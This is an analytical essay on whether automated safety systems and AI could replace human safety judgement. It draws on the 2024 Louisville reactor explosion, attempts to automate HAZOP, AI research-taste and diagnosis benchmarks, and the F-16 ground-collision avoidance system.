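# Whether fully automated safety systems can replace human safety judgement, and what they would still depend on

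## What safety functions and safety judgement are

An automated safety system is equipment or software that detects a dangerous condition and acts on it without waiting for a person to decide. Such systems shut down nuclear reactors, brake cars and stop machines when someone lifts a guard. People still do much of the other safety work. They look for ways a plant or a vehicle could hurt someone, weigh how bad each would be, settle how much protection is enough, and decide when to stop. Whether automated systems could take over that work too depends partly on what it consists of, and most of it is needed to make even a single pressure vessel safe.

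### A relief system that opened by itself

A pressure vessel is a closed tank that holds gas or liquid above atmospheric pressure. If the pressure rises too far, the tank bursts, so engineers fit a relief system that opens automatically at a chosen pressure and lets some of the contents out. That pressure is the set point, the value of a measurement at which a protective action starts. Reactor 6, a 2,500-gallon vessel at a caramel-colouring factory in Louisville, Kentucky, had a relief system with a set point of 75 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), which was also the vessel's maximum allowable working pressure.

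The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) reconstructs an accident on 12 November 2024 in which a reactor's relief system opened but did not prevent an explosion. At 2:39 p.m. the valve on the reactor's ordinary vent pipe closed and stuck, trapping the gases. Temperature and pressure rose, and the sugar in the batch began to decompose faster than normal, producing more heat and carbon dioxide. The relief system opened at 2:54. The pressure dropped briefly, then climbed again, and at 2:57 the reactor burst, killing two employees and seriously injuring three others. The highest recorded pressure was 237 psig.

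The relief system opened at 2:54 without anyone having to decide that it should. The investigators concluded that it "functioned as designed but was undersized". It would have had to be about four times larger to handle this reaction.

People had made the important decisions years earlier, when they settled which events the relief system should cope with, what pressure was too high, how wide the opening should be and where the contents could go. On Reactor 6, the contents went to a catch tank, then through a scrubber (which cleans the gas) and into the open air, at a site whose nearest house was less than 100 feet away. Some of these were barely decisions. Staff told the investigators that the design followed that of an older vessel, Reactor 2, and the site had no record of why Reactor 2's relief system was the size it was.

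### Hazard, risk and judgement

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A vessel full of hot sugar syrup is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on how likely it is to burst and who is nearby. Reactor 6 stood 40 feet from a control room with no blast protection. The guide also uses "safe" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, to mean protected from recognised hazards rather than from all hazards. Everyone on site can therefore call a vessel safe even though it has a hazard that nobody has recognised.

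A safety function is a defined action that brings a system to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a stated condition occurs. One example is opening a relief valve at 75 psig. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005) gives the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Analysis of how people clean the blade might show that lifting the cover more than 5 mm must trigger the brake, and that the blade must then stop within one second. The safety function consists of the braking action and those two limits. A separate risk assessment determines how dependable the function must be, based on how severe an injury could be, from a bruise to a lost hand, and how often operators lift the cover, from many times a day to less than once a month. A sensor that cuts the power to an overheating motor also performs a safety function, but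 heat-resistant insulation on the same motor does not, because it protects the motor without detecting anything.

The numbers come from a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, which engineers normally do before the system operates. In 2008 the owner of the Louisville site hired consultants for one type of hazard analysis, a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team applies guide words such as "more" or "no" to each part of a design and asks what would follow. The team listed a blocked vent valve among the possible causes of high pressure in the reactors, but did not list decomposing sugar. It also recommended testing how two other ingredients react. In 2012 the company tested a full recipe containing them, and temperature and pressure rose steeply. The company then enlarged the relief valves on the two reactors that made that recipe. It did not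 ask whether its other recipes would behave the same way, and it did not use the results when it installed Reactor 6 in 2021.

Such a gap would not surprise most engineers. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) writes that in 40 years of safety engineering she never met a colleague who believed designers could foresee and prevent everything.

Safety judgement is the work that surrounds a safety function: deciding what counts as a hazard, how serious it is, how much risk to accept and what to do when the rules do not fit. At Louisville, someone had to judge whether one alarming test result applied only to one recipe or to sugar in general. People also use judgement during emergencies, and they can use it badly. Site procedure called for evacuation once Reactor 6 passed its safe pressure and temperature limits. The staff were poorly trained on those limits and had no alarm to mark them, and they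 stayed to look for the fault. They would have done better to follow a simple rule mechanically.

### From measurement to movement

Automatic protection usually has three parts. The 61508 Association's *What is Functional Safety?* describes a sensor that measures a variable, a processor that compares the value with a predetermined limit, and an actuator that responds. Engineers often call the middle part the logic. It can be a computer program or something much simpler. Reactor 6's relief system began with a rupture disc, a thin piece of metal that bursts at a given pressure, acting as sensor, logic and actuator.

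The vent valve on the same reactor depended on several separate devices. An instrument measured the pressure. A programmable controller compared it with the set point for the batch, 12 psig, and sent a signal to a device that turned the valve using compressed air. Springs were meant to push the valve open if the air supply failed. On the day of the accident, the controller sent the signal to open fully at 2:40, a minute after the valve had closed, but the valve stayed shut. The investigators could not establish which component had failed. The site recorded the signals to the valve but not its actual position, so the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had to work out the position from camera footage and readings at the scrubber.

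Protection can therefore fail even when the logic is right. More computing in the middle of the chain would not have freed that valve, though it might have helped someone notice sooner that the signal no longer matched the pressure.

### Action, analysis and authority

Automating an action means a machine carries out a step people have already chosen, as the relief system did. Automating an analysis means software does some of the looking and estimating. A program that read the 2012 test results and warned that every sugar-based recipe might behave the same way would have automated analysis, but it would not have made any valve larger. Automating the authority to decide goes further, because the system could, without a manager's agreement, change the 75 psig, take Reactor 6 out of service or refuse to start a batch.

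ISO/IEC separates risk analysis, which identifies hazards and estimates risk, from risk evaluation, which determines whether the risk is tolerable. A complete risk analysis can therefore leave that decision open. What is tolerable depends partly on society's current values.

Authority also varies independently of ability. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a paper on software that runs computer services, grades systems by the strongest action they take without a new human decision, and gives no credit for the size or fluency of the model. A program that chooses its own diagnostic queries but may only read data has ability but little authority. A simple controller that may carry out one pre-approved repair has authority but hardly any ability to diagnose. A relief valve is an extreme case of such a controller, since it has no understanding and nobody can overrule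 it in time.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, draws a similar line in a concept paper of March 2024 that sorts uses of artificial intelligence into levels. At Level 1, a person makes the decisions with the system's support and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions, but a person keeps full oversight, can override it at any time and stays accountable. At Level 3, the system has full authority to make and implement decisions, either under remote monitoring or with no user involved. EASA adds that giving a system full authority will need separate thought about accountability. This matters because "authority" can mean either the power to decide or the right to decide, and having the power does not by itself confer the right. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025) uses the first sense, defining authority as a system's ability to control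 its own analysis, organising, deciding and acting.

### No person in the moment, and no person at all

A fully automated safety system, in the usual sense, detects danger, decides and acts without a person deciding in the individual case. People can still have a part in it. Automatic emergency braking acts faster than the driver can, but ISO/SAE (2021), the standard that defines levels of driving automation, excludes it from those levels because it acts only for a moment and the driver keeps driving. Even a self-driving car has operating limits, the places and conditions in which people allow it to work. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) points out that a hypothetical car able to drive anywhere would still not choose its passenger's destination.

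Writers use "autonomous" in different senses, so the word alone does not show how much people still do. *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, by Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues, describes automated systems as following clear, repeatable rules on unambiguous data. It describes autonomous systems as making decisions under uncertainty, though they may still interact with people. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) reports a usage that limits the word to machines with some ability to learn, and finds no clear dividing line. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) uses the word only for systems that make their own decisions and act on them without human supervision.

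These definitions conflict when applied to simple equipment. The relief system on Reactor 6 acted without supervision, but it also followed one fixed rule and learned nothing. It seems clearest to call it automated and to reserve "autonomous" for systems that choose among actions when the situation is uncertain. Either kind of system can be fully automated in the sense above.

### What "replace" can mean

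Saying that a system replaces a person may mean that it does the task as well as the person did. It may mean that the system does the task without human input, such as settings, information or corrections. Or it may mean that the system is entitled to do the task, so that its decision properly settles the matter for the people it affects.

Discussion of the subject easily shifts between these. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Replace an EHS Professional?*, Bodiagina (2026), a workplace-safety specialist, begins with layoffs at a technology company and asks whether her own profession is next. Her evidence is a contest in which a trade magazine showed 11 photographs from real audits to its readers and to a GPT-based model, and compared the hazards that each found. This tests whether the model can do the task as well as the readers. A perfect score would not show that the model could manage without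 someone to choose what to photograph, nor would it change employers' duty to remove recognised hazards under the American law that Bodiagina cites.

Reactor 6 shows how much the meanings can differ. Its relief system did its narrow task, detecting and releasing excess pressure, at least as well as a person could have. In April 2003, another vessel at the same factory, which had no relief device or alarm, burst and killed a worker. The operators had other jobs to do while it heated and did not notice its temperature pass the target.

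But the relief system on Reactor 6 depended on human input. People chose its set point, its discharge pipe and its opening of 4.186 square inches. According to modelling done after the accident, the relief valve needed an opening of at least 16.74 square inches. The equipment could not reveal or correct the difference.

The law left people, rather than the relief system, to decide whether the protection was enough. Under the pressure-vessel code that Kentucky has adopted as law, the vessel's owner or operator must identify every potential overpressure scenario and determine the protection against each. State law also requires an official inspection before a new installation operates. Neither the site nor its contractor applied for the permit, and the company ran Reactor 6 without an inspection.

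The relief system at Louisville depended on people, who got it wrong even though they already had useful test results in their files. Someone who favours automation could fairly cite this as a reason to automate the analysis too.

Whether software can replace safety judgement as a whole involves three questions. Could it match competent people at finding hazards, weighing risks and handling cases outside the rules, even when they rely on tacit knowledge that they cannot fully put into words? Could it keep doing so without people to inform, maintain or correct it? And if it could, would it be entitled to decide how much risk people must bear?

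## The argument that more computing power will allow safety to be automated

Comparing one alarming test result with every recipe on a site, which nobody did at Louisville, is dull work for people and cheap work for a computer, and computing gets cheaper all the time. A general argument for handing safety work to software starts from there:

1. The computing power that a given sum of money buys keeps growing.
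2. Safety work is the processing of information. An analyst takes in drawings, measurements and records of past accidents, and produces hazards, estimates of risk and decisions.
3. Performance at processing information rises with computing power, so machines will come to do safety work better than competent people.
4. Where machines do the work better, replacing people makes everyone safer.
5. Safety work therefore can be automated, and it should be.

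The argument combines claims made for different purposes by different people, some of whom would reject its conclusion. Process engineers have hoped that faster computers would improve hazard analysis, vendors promise longer lists of scenarios than a team could write, and some AI researchers think computing power beats human expertise almost everywhere in the long run.

### Hazard analysis by computer

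HAZOP is an obvious candidate for automation because it takes so much human time. In *How Can We Improve HAZOP, Our Old Work Horse*, Pasman and Rogers (2016) estimate that it takes a team of at least five people one to eight weeks, and plants may have to repeat it every five years. The work is also tiring. In a companion paper, *HAZOP*, they report that the recommended practice is to meet for only half a day at a time because teams get much less done in the afternoon. Even then, a team cannot guarantee that it has covered everything.

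Engineers have tried to automate part of this work since the late 1980s. One approach, which a group at Purdue University made well known in the mid-1990s, represents the plant as a directed graph. Each point stands for a variable, such as the pressure in a tank, and each arrow for the influence of one variable on another. The program assumes that a variable is too high, then follows the arrows backwards to possible causes and forwards to consequences. For Reactor 6, an arrow from the opening of the vent valve to the pressure would lead the program to list a blocked vent as a cause of high pressure, as the human team did in 2008. It would list decomposing sugar only if someone had drawn an arrow from temperature to gas production.

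The results of such tools varied widely. One from 2005, for pharmaceutical plants, cut the time spent by about half. HAZID's developers reported that only about 10 to 30% of the scenarios their tool produced were correct and useful. Others claimed much better results, but Pasman and Rogers found no systematic trial that compared the tools' results with those of human teams.

Pasman and Rogers credit growing computing power with making the tools more efficient, since software can now extract data from design drawings and simulate the process. But they write that full automation of HAZOP "will be beyond any capability". They were judging the tools of the mid-2010s, before large language models (the systems behind today's chatbots), so their verdict is weak evidence about what software can do in 2026.

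Vendors make bolder claims. In February 2025 Schneider Electric, which makes industrial control equipment, announced a patent for using AI to analyse hazards and check the protection against them. According to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Adding AI to process safety* (2025), a Schneider director expected the technique to generate more combinations of scenarios and deviations than had been humanly possible. That may well be true, but a longer list is better only if the additional entries are real hazards. If seven to nine entries in ten are useless, as with HAZID, someone has to spend time removing them.

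### Sutton's general version

The argument for expecting much more than this from computing power comes from outside safety engineering. In the short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the prominent AI researcher Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that exploit computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin. These general methods are search, in which a program works through possibilities, and learning, in which it improves from data or practice.

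Sutton's evidence is historical. Chess researchers spent years encoding what strong players understand, but in 1997 a program based on massive search beat the world champion. Go followed about 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did far more computation beat methods based on words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes. Sutton sees the same pattern each time, in which researchers build in their own knowledge, which helps at first and satisfies them, but progress then levels off and a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach of relying on more computation.

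Sutton's argument gives defenders of automation a good answer to the disappointing record of the HAZOP tools. Those programs contained rules and arrows that engineers had written down, and Sutton expects the performance of such systems to level off. If he is right, the tools' failures are little evidence against systems that learn from thousands of plants and accident reports.

The analogy has a gap, though. The rules of chess and Go determine who has won, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every game. Developers of speech and vision systems could compare the output with what a person had said or what a picture showed. In all four of Sutton's fields, more computing power allowed more attempts, and developers could easily tell good attempts from bad ones. The argument depends more on whether hazard analysis offers a similar test than on how fast computers become.

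### What search can find

Suppose a plant has 40 components, and each can be working or failed in one of two ways, as a valve can stick open or shut. With three states per component, there are 3^40, or about 1.2 × 10^19, possible combinations. A computer checking a billion combinations a second would take about 385 years to check them all. At a trillion a second, it would take about 141 days.

Faster computers help little, because each additional component triples the number of combinations. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about six more components in the same time, and real plants have far more than 40.

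A sensible program would limit its checks, for example to the 82,240 cases in which one, two or three components have failed at once. If each check were a one-second simulation, the computer would finish in under 23 hours. A team that gave each case five minutes would need about 6,850 hours, or nearly seven years of half-day meetings. The defender of automation is right on this point, because a computer can do checks that no team does, and some accidents do come from odd combinations of failures that nobody thought to consider together.

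Suppose an operator has connected a temporary hose from a water line to one of the tanks to flush it, and has left the hose in place. The tank's usual contents react violently with water. The drawing shows 40 components but not the hose, so none of the 1.2 × 10^19 combinations includes it. The program could check them all, however fast it runs, without finding the hazard. If someone added the hose to the drawing, even a slow computer would find the hazard almost at once, because a single failure is enough to cause the reaction.

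Trevor Kletz, one of the engineers present when HAZOP began in the 1960s, raised this problem in 1997. Pasman and Rogers report that he was impressed by the Purdue group's results but warned that some dangerous conditions do not appear on a plant's drawings, and that at least one member of a team would know about them and mention them.

A system that had learned enough chemistry could supply the missing arrow at Louisville by itself, because it is a general fact that sugar decomposes and gives off gas when overheated. The hose is different because its presence is a fact about one plant on one afternoon. A system trained on other plants might learn that people often leave hoses connected, which is a good reason to check for one, but it could not learn from them that there is one at this plant.

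### Performance on tasks that seem to need judgement

Computers have long been good at searching through known combinations. The claim that more computing power will improve performance at safety work in general needs evidence from tasks closer to judgement, and a good deal of it has appeared in 2026.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.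 The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Further computer checks, described in Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed the result. Because of these checks, people could know that the proof was right without trusting Claude's judgement or even following it.

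Most research gives no such certainty, and people often call the ability to choose promising experiments "taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether language models have it, using eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as choosing data to train a model on. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one throughout, ran it on a single processor and reported the results. The model then chose the next experiment, and this continued until it had used 40 hours of processor time. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same coding agent and the same limit on processor time, and the best human attempt on each task was the standard for comparison.

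Each model's score measured its efficiency relative to an expert's. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a result that the model reached in 20, the model scored 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Since December 2025, the leading models' score has doubled about every three months. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

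Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the link with computing power directly, by varying how much reasoning one model, Claude Opus 5.0, did. Its score rose as it reasoned more. When they made it keep thinking while experiments ran, it became 1.38 times as efficient as at its previous maximum, although the interval around that figure (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no gain.

The models had weaknesses that would matter in safety work. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. An analyst with that habit could take one lucky test of a relief valve as proof that it works. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but none of the experts' submissions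 did either.

### How much depends on having a score

Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify. A program scored each attempt, typically in under ten minutes, and gave the model feedback. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the fall is not statistically significant, and the comparison disadvantages the model because the experts could see their scores. Still, a halving is about what one would expect if quick feedback accounts for much of the success. Without that feedback, the model built its own test in almost every run.

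*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate benchmark from TasteVal, goes further by giving models no score at all. It asks them to judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. No experiment showed which was better, so the right answer was the one that experienced researchers preferred. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly, and estimate that another researcher would agree with the answer 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked that answer 60% of the time. Most others did little better than guessing, including Claude Opus 5, which had slightly outdone the experts on those four TasteVal tasks when it could see its score.

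More computing helped here as well. Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length. But there were so few pairs that each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

TASTE does not on its own prove that models lack judgement where nobody can check the answer. The researchers whose preferences serve as the answer key agreed on only 53% of comparisons before discussing them. A model that judged proposals better than they did would lose marks for it, so a test of this kind can show models approaching human judgement but cannot show them surpassing it.

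### Diagnosis, where the answer comes later

Medical diagnosis resembles hazard analysis more closely than mathematics does. A doctor starts with a few symptoms, decides what to ask and which tests to order, and judges when to stop. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis.

The test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system, or a human doctor, sees two or three sentences about the patient and must request everything else from a second language model, the Gatekeeper, which has the complete file and provides only what is requested. A third model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if the treatment would be largely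 the same. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's AI health unit, explained the design in NDTV's *Microsoft AI Beats Doctors In Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases*: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026. Its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the difficult cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with access to reference materials, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. The physicians' score on the difficult cases is based on only 56 of the 304, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka doktorları geride bıraktı! Teşhis testinde yüzde 83 başarı*. The comparison also left out the specialists and teams who would normally handle such patients.

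Doctors had helped to design the system's panel of simulated doctors, and the panel improved a weak model's score much more than a strong one's, which fits Sutton's view well. UA.News's *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5, the OpenAI model inside the system, scored 78.9% on the difficult cases with only a short prompt. The panel therefore added only about four points. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, it raised the score from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

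The test depends on somebody already knowing the answer. Every case file contained the diagnosis doctors had eventually reached, and even those diagnoses were not fully reliable. Libnanews's *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that when clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases, they corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13. When a doctor or a system asked for something that was not in the file, the Gatekeeper invented a plausible result consistent with the rest of the case. This keeps a medical test fair, but it would be dangerous at a plant. If the plant had a hose that was missing from its file, the plausible answer to a question about it would be that there was no hose.

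### Whether anyone can check a hazard analysis

One kind of claim in a hazard analysis is that a particular hazard exists, and people can often check that. For example, heating a sample of Reactor 6's syrup in a laboratory would have shown whether it could decompose and how fast the pressure would rise. Software can propose possible hazards and experiments can show whether they are real, so the gains seen in TasteVal should carry over reasonably well, though tests on real plants are slower and more expensive than running a scoring program.

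The other claim is that the list leaves out nothing important, and nobody can check that directly. An explosion can show that the list was incomplete, but ten years without a serious accident are very little evidence that it is complete, since such accidents are rare even at badly run sites.

The Riemann hypothesis is also a claim that infinitely many cases contain no exception, and a computer could check a proof of it. But mathematical definitions fix everything that can matter to that proof. A plant can be affected by things its drawing leaves out, such as a hose that someone attaches later, so a proof about the drawing is reliable for the plant only to the extent that the drawing is complete and accurate.

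Trials of hazard-finding software, including those with language models, therefore have to use a substitute for the complete list. Researchers can withhold a known accident and see whether the software predicts it, roughly as Microsoft did with diagnoses. But published accidents may well be in the software's training data, and they include only hazards that someone has since recognised. Researchers can also measure agreement with experts, but this has the same ceiling as in TASTE. It seems better to deliberately build faults into a plant or simulation and count how many each analyst finds, although this covers only the kinds of fault that the trial's designers thought of.

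### What a defender can answer

Defenders of automation can fairly reply to the hose example that software doesn't have to rely on the drawing alone. It could compare camera images of the plant with the drawing, and prompt the operators on each shift to report any unusual connections they had made. MAI-DxO already does well at requesting missing information. Such a system could plausibly have spotted the stuck valve at Louisville from camera footage within the first minute.

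This is a valid answer, but it changes the argument, because the improvement now comes from cameras, access to the site and people willing to reply, as well as from computing power. The Gatekeeper always answered, but an operator who left a hose connected against the rules may have forgotten it or may prefer not to mention it. More computing power could help a system choose better questions and notice suspicious replies, but someone still has to let it inspect the site. Knowledge that operators have never put into words is even harder to obtain.

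The defender can also point out that people can't check whether their lists are complete either. The 2008 team at Louisville did not know that it had missed decomposing sugar. If neither a team nor a program can prove that its list is complete, it is unfair to demand proof only from the program, and it is more useful to compare how much each one misses. I think this reply is correct, and it removes one common reason for rejecting automation outright, but it is not evidence that software misses less.

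Some skills that were supposed to need human judgement have turned out not to. Until this year, choosing experiments could reasonably have been thought to need it. Baig and colleagues themselves think that future models could close the gap on their test. Anyone who bases the case against automation on a present weakness of language models may need a new argument within months.

Finally, a low-cost analysis could be repeated more often. A company will not repeat a HAZOP after every recipe change if each one means paying a team for weeks of work. If a program could do a comparable job for a few hundred dollars, the company could run it after every change. At Louisville, that would have included the installation of Reactor 6, when even a mediocre analysis might have done more good than an excellent one in 2008.

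### Better than people, or better with them

Even if software comes to find more hazards than a team, keeping the team may still be safer than replacing it. For example, a plant might have 100 hazards, of which a team finds 70 and a program finds 90. Replacing the team with the program would increase the number found by 20. But if the two miss hazards independently, together they would find about 97, so removing the team would lose about seven. If the program finds everything the team does, removing the team loses nothing. The loss depends on how much the hazards they miss overlap, and comparing their totals does not measure that.

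However, skilled people are scarce, and a team repeating the program's work can't do other work at the same time. Pasman and Rogers suggest using the time that automation frees to study start-ups, shutdowns and other non-routine work, where accidents are common. Finding seven more hazards there could be worth more than finding seven in the plant's ordinary operation. This supports moving people to other safety work rather than doing without them.

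### Which premises hold up

The growth of computing power is the argument's least doubtful premise and perhaps its least important. Computers can already work through every combination of three component failures in a 40-component plant in a day, but the description of the plant limits how good the result is.

The premise that safety work is information processing is true of much of that work, including most of what a HAZOP team does in a meeting room. But it leaves out collecting the information, which can mean walking round a site or heating a sample of syrup. It also reduces the decision about how much risk people should bear to another calculation, and neither TasteVal nor the diagnosis study is relevant to who may make that decision.

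There is now strong evidence that performance rises with computing power on tasks with a quick and reliable score. For tasks without one, the evidence is thin and points weakly the same way. It would be surprising if hazard analysis were a complete exception to the trend, but no result described here measures how many real hazards software misses on a real plant, or shows that people add nothing once software does well. Road crashes are frequent enough to count, so driverless cars can provide some direct evidence on whether replacing people is safer. For process plants, the most useful experiment would use working sites whose equipment differs from the drawings in ways known only to the organisers. Software that can use cameras and ask questions, human teams, and the two together would each analyse the sites, and the organisers would count what each group missed.

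## Safety functions that already work without a human decision

Machines took over some safety work from people years ago, so we can examine their record instead of forecasting whether they could do it. Fighter aircraft are one of the clearest examples.

### A dive that the pilot could not end

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out over the Arizona desert in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him to recover as the aircraft passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude" and then "pull up". At about the time of the instructor's last call, the Automatic Ground Collision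 Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The aircraft had been losing more than 900 feet a second, so it would fall 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds. The instructor understood the danger but could not reach the controls. The warnings were correct, but the student was unconscious and could not respond to them. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the instructor did not know at first whether the student had woken up or the system had acted.

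Conscious pilots also hit the ground, because they are distracted, disoriented or fixed on a target. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed the programme for the U.S. Air Force in 2003, found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots were incapacitated or reacted too slowly to avoid the ground, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. A working version of Auto GCAS had existed since the early 1990s, but the Air Force had halted the programme because of a study that, Mapes told Shapiro, "did not have denominators". Mapes obtained the missing figures for flying hours, which turned accident counts into rates and made the case for the system clear. Auto GCAS entered service in 2014.

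### How the system picks its moment

Auto GCAS gets the aircraft's position and altitude from GPS and other navigation instruments, and looks up the surrounding terrain in an onboard database. It then predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the terrain.

A diving aircraft is always heading for the ground, so its current course alone is a poor guide to whether it can still avoid a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but it is no longer safe, because braking cannot stop it in time. Similarly, an aircraft is safe only while an immediate pull-up would still clear the terrain. The system's set point is the last moment at which it would.

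This set point changes continually, unlike the 75 psig on Reactor 6. An aircraft diving at 60 degrees and 400 knots loses about 1,700 feet in a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. The loss grows with the square of the speed, so at 600 knots it is about 3,750 feet. These rough figures ignore the time needed to roll upright and any change in speed. A fixed minimum altitude would be too low for some dives and needlessly high for others.

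When a collision is near, the system prompts the pilot to pull up. If the pilot does nothing, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. The pilot can override it, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) states that none of this involves machine learning.

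### Why preventing collisions comes last

The system's designers worked to three requirements, in strict order of priority. First, the system must do no harm, which means it must not throw the aircraft out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or endanger either. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, close formation, air combat or attacks on ground targets. Third, it must prevent collisions.

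The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing ground collisions last among its priorities because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that pulled up whenever this looked dangerous would itself be a hazard. They therefore made it wait until after the point at which a pilot would normally have acted. By then there is little left to interpret, because hardly any pilot who intended to survive would still be on that path. The ranking was a human judgement about which errors were worse, and the software applies it unchanged.

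In flight tests that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. By July 2020 it had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop it. An undated page from Lockheed Martin, which also helped develop it, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. In 2016 the Air Force had predicted that the system would save 10 lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s. The system passed that number within about six years of entering service. Investigators can credit these saves to the system with some confidence because cockpit recordings show how little time remained.

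Ground collisions account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these. It could therefore prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths, although the 98% is the developer's own figure. The effect on aircraft losses is less certain. AFRL has attributed roughly half of F-16 losses to ground collisions, while Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, gives 26% of aircraft losses. Even the lower figure would make the system very worthwhile. The U.S. Navy now plans to install it on two of its own aircraft types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

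### Failures that last seconds

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives a general rule for when a process needs an automatic safety response. If operators can leave the process alone for several minutes while they work out what is wrong, they can shut it down by hand. With less time, they may be able to gain some by using responses they have practised until they no longer need to think. But if a failure happens within a few seconds and without warning, the process needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

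Bainbridge's paper is better known for its doubts about people who monitor automation, but it also makes a strong case for automatic action. On this view, some processes should be allowed to run only with automation, though people must still decide which consequences of failure are unacceptable. At Louisville, the explosion came three minutes after the relief system opened, which was too little time for the staff to find the fault. By Bainbridge's reasoning, the company should not have run Reactor 6 until it had a relief system that could cope.

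Bainbridge's example of a system that can fail within seconds is a pressurised water reactor, a common type of nuclear reactor. In a typical design, electromagnets hold neutron-absorbing control rods above the core. Sensors track the reactor's power, pressure and temperature, and when enough of them show that a value has passed its limit, the protection logic cuts the current to the magnets. The rods drop under gravity and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. A loss of electricity, one of the most likely faults, also makes the rods drop.

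A reactor still needs cooling to stay safe after the chain reaction stops, because the fuel keeps giving off heat, at first about 6 or 7% of full power. When the earthquake of March 2011 struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, the running reactors shut down automatically, as designed. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

### Driverless cars and the people they share the road with

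A car in a city faces many dangers, each less severe than the main one an F-16 faces near the ground. The robotaxi company Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

Waymo's crash data come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. A crash counts as an injury crash if anyone was hurt, including pedestrians and people in other cars, regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways.

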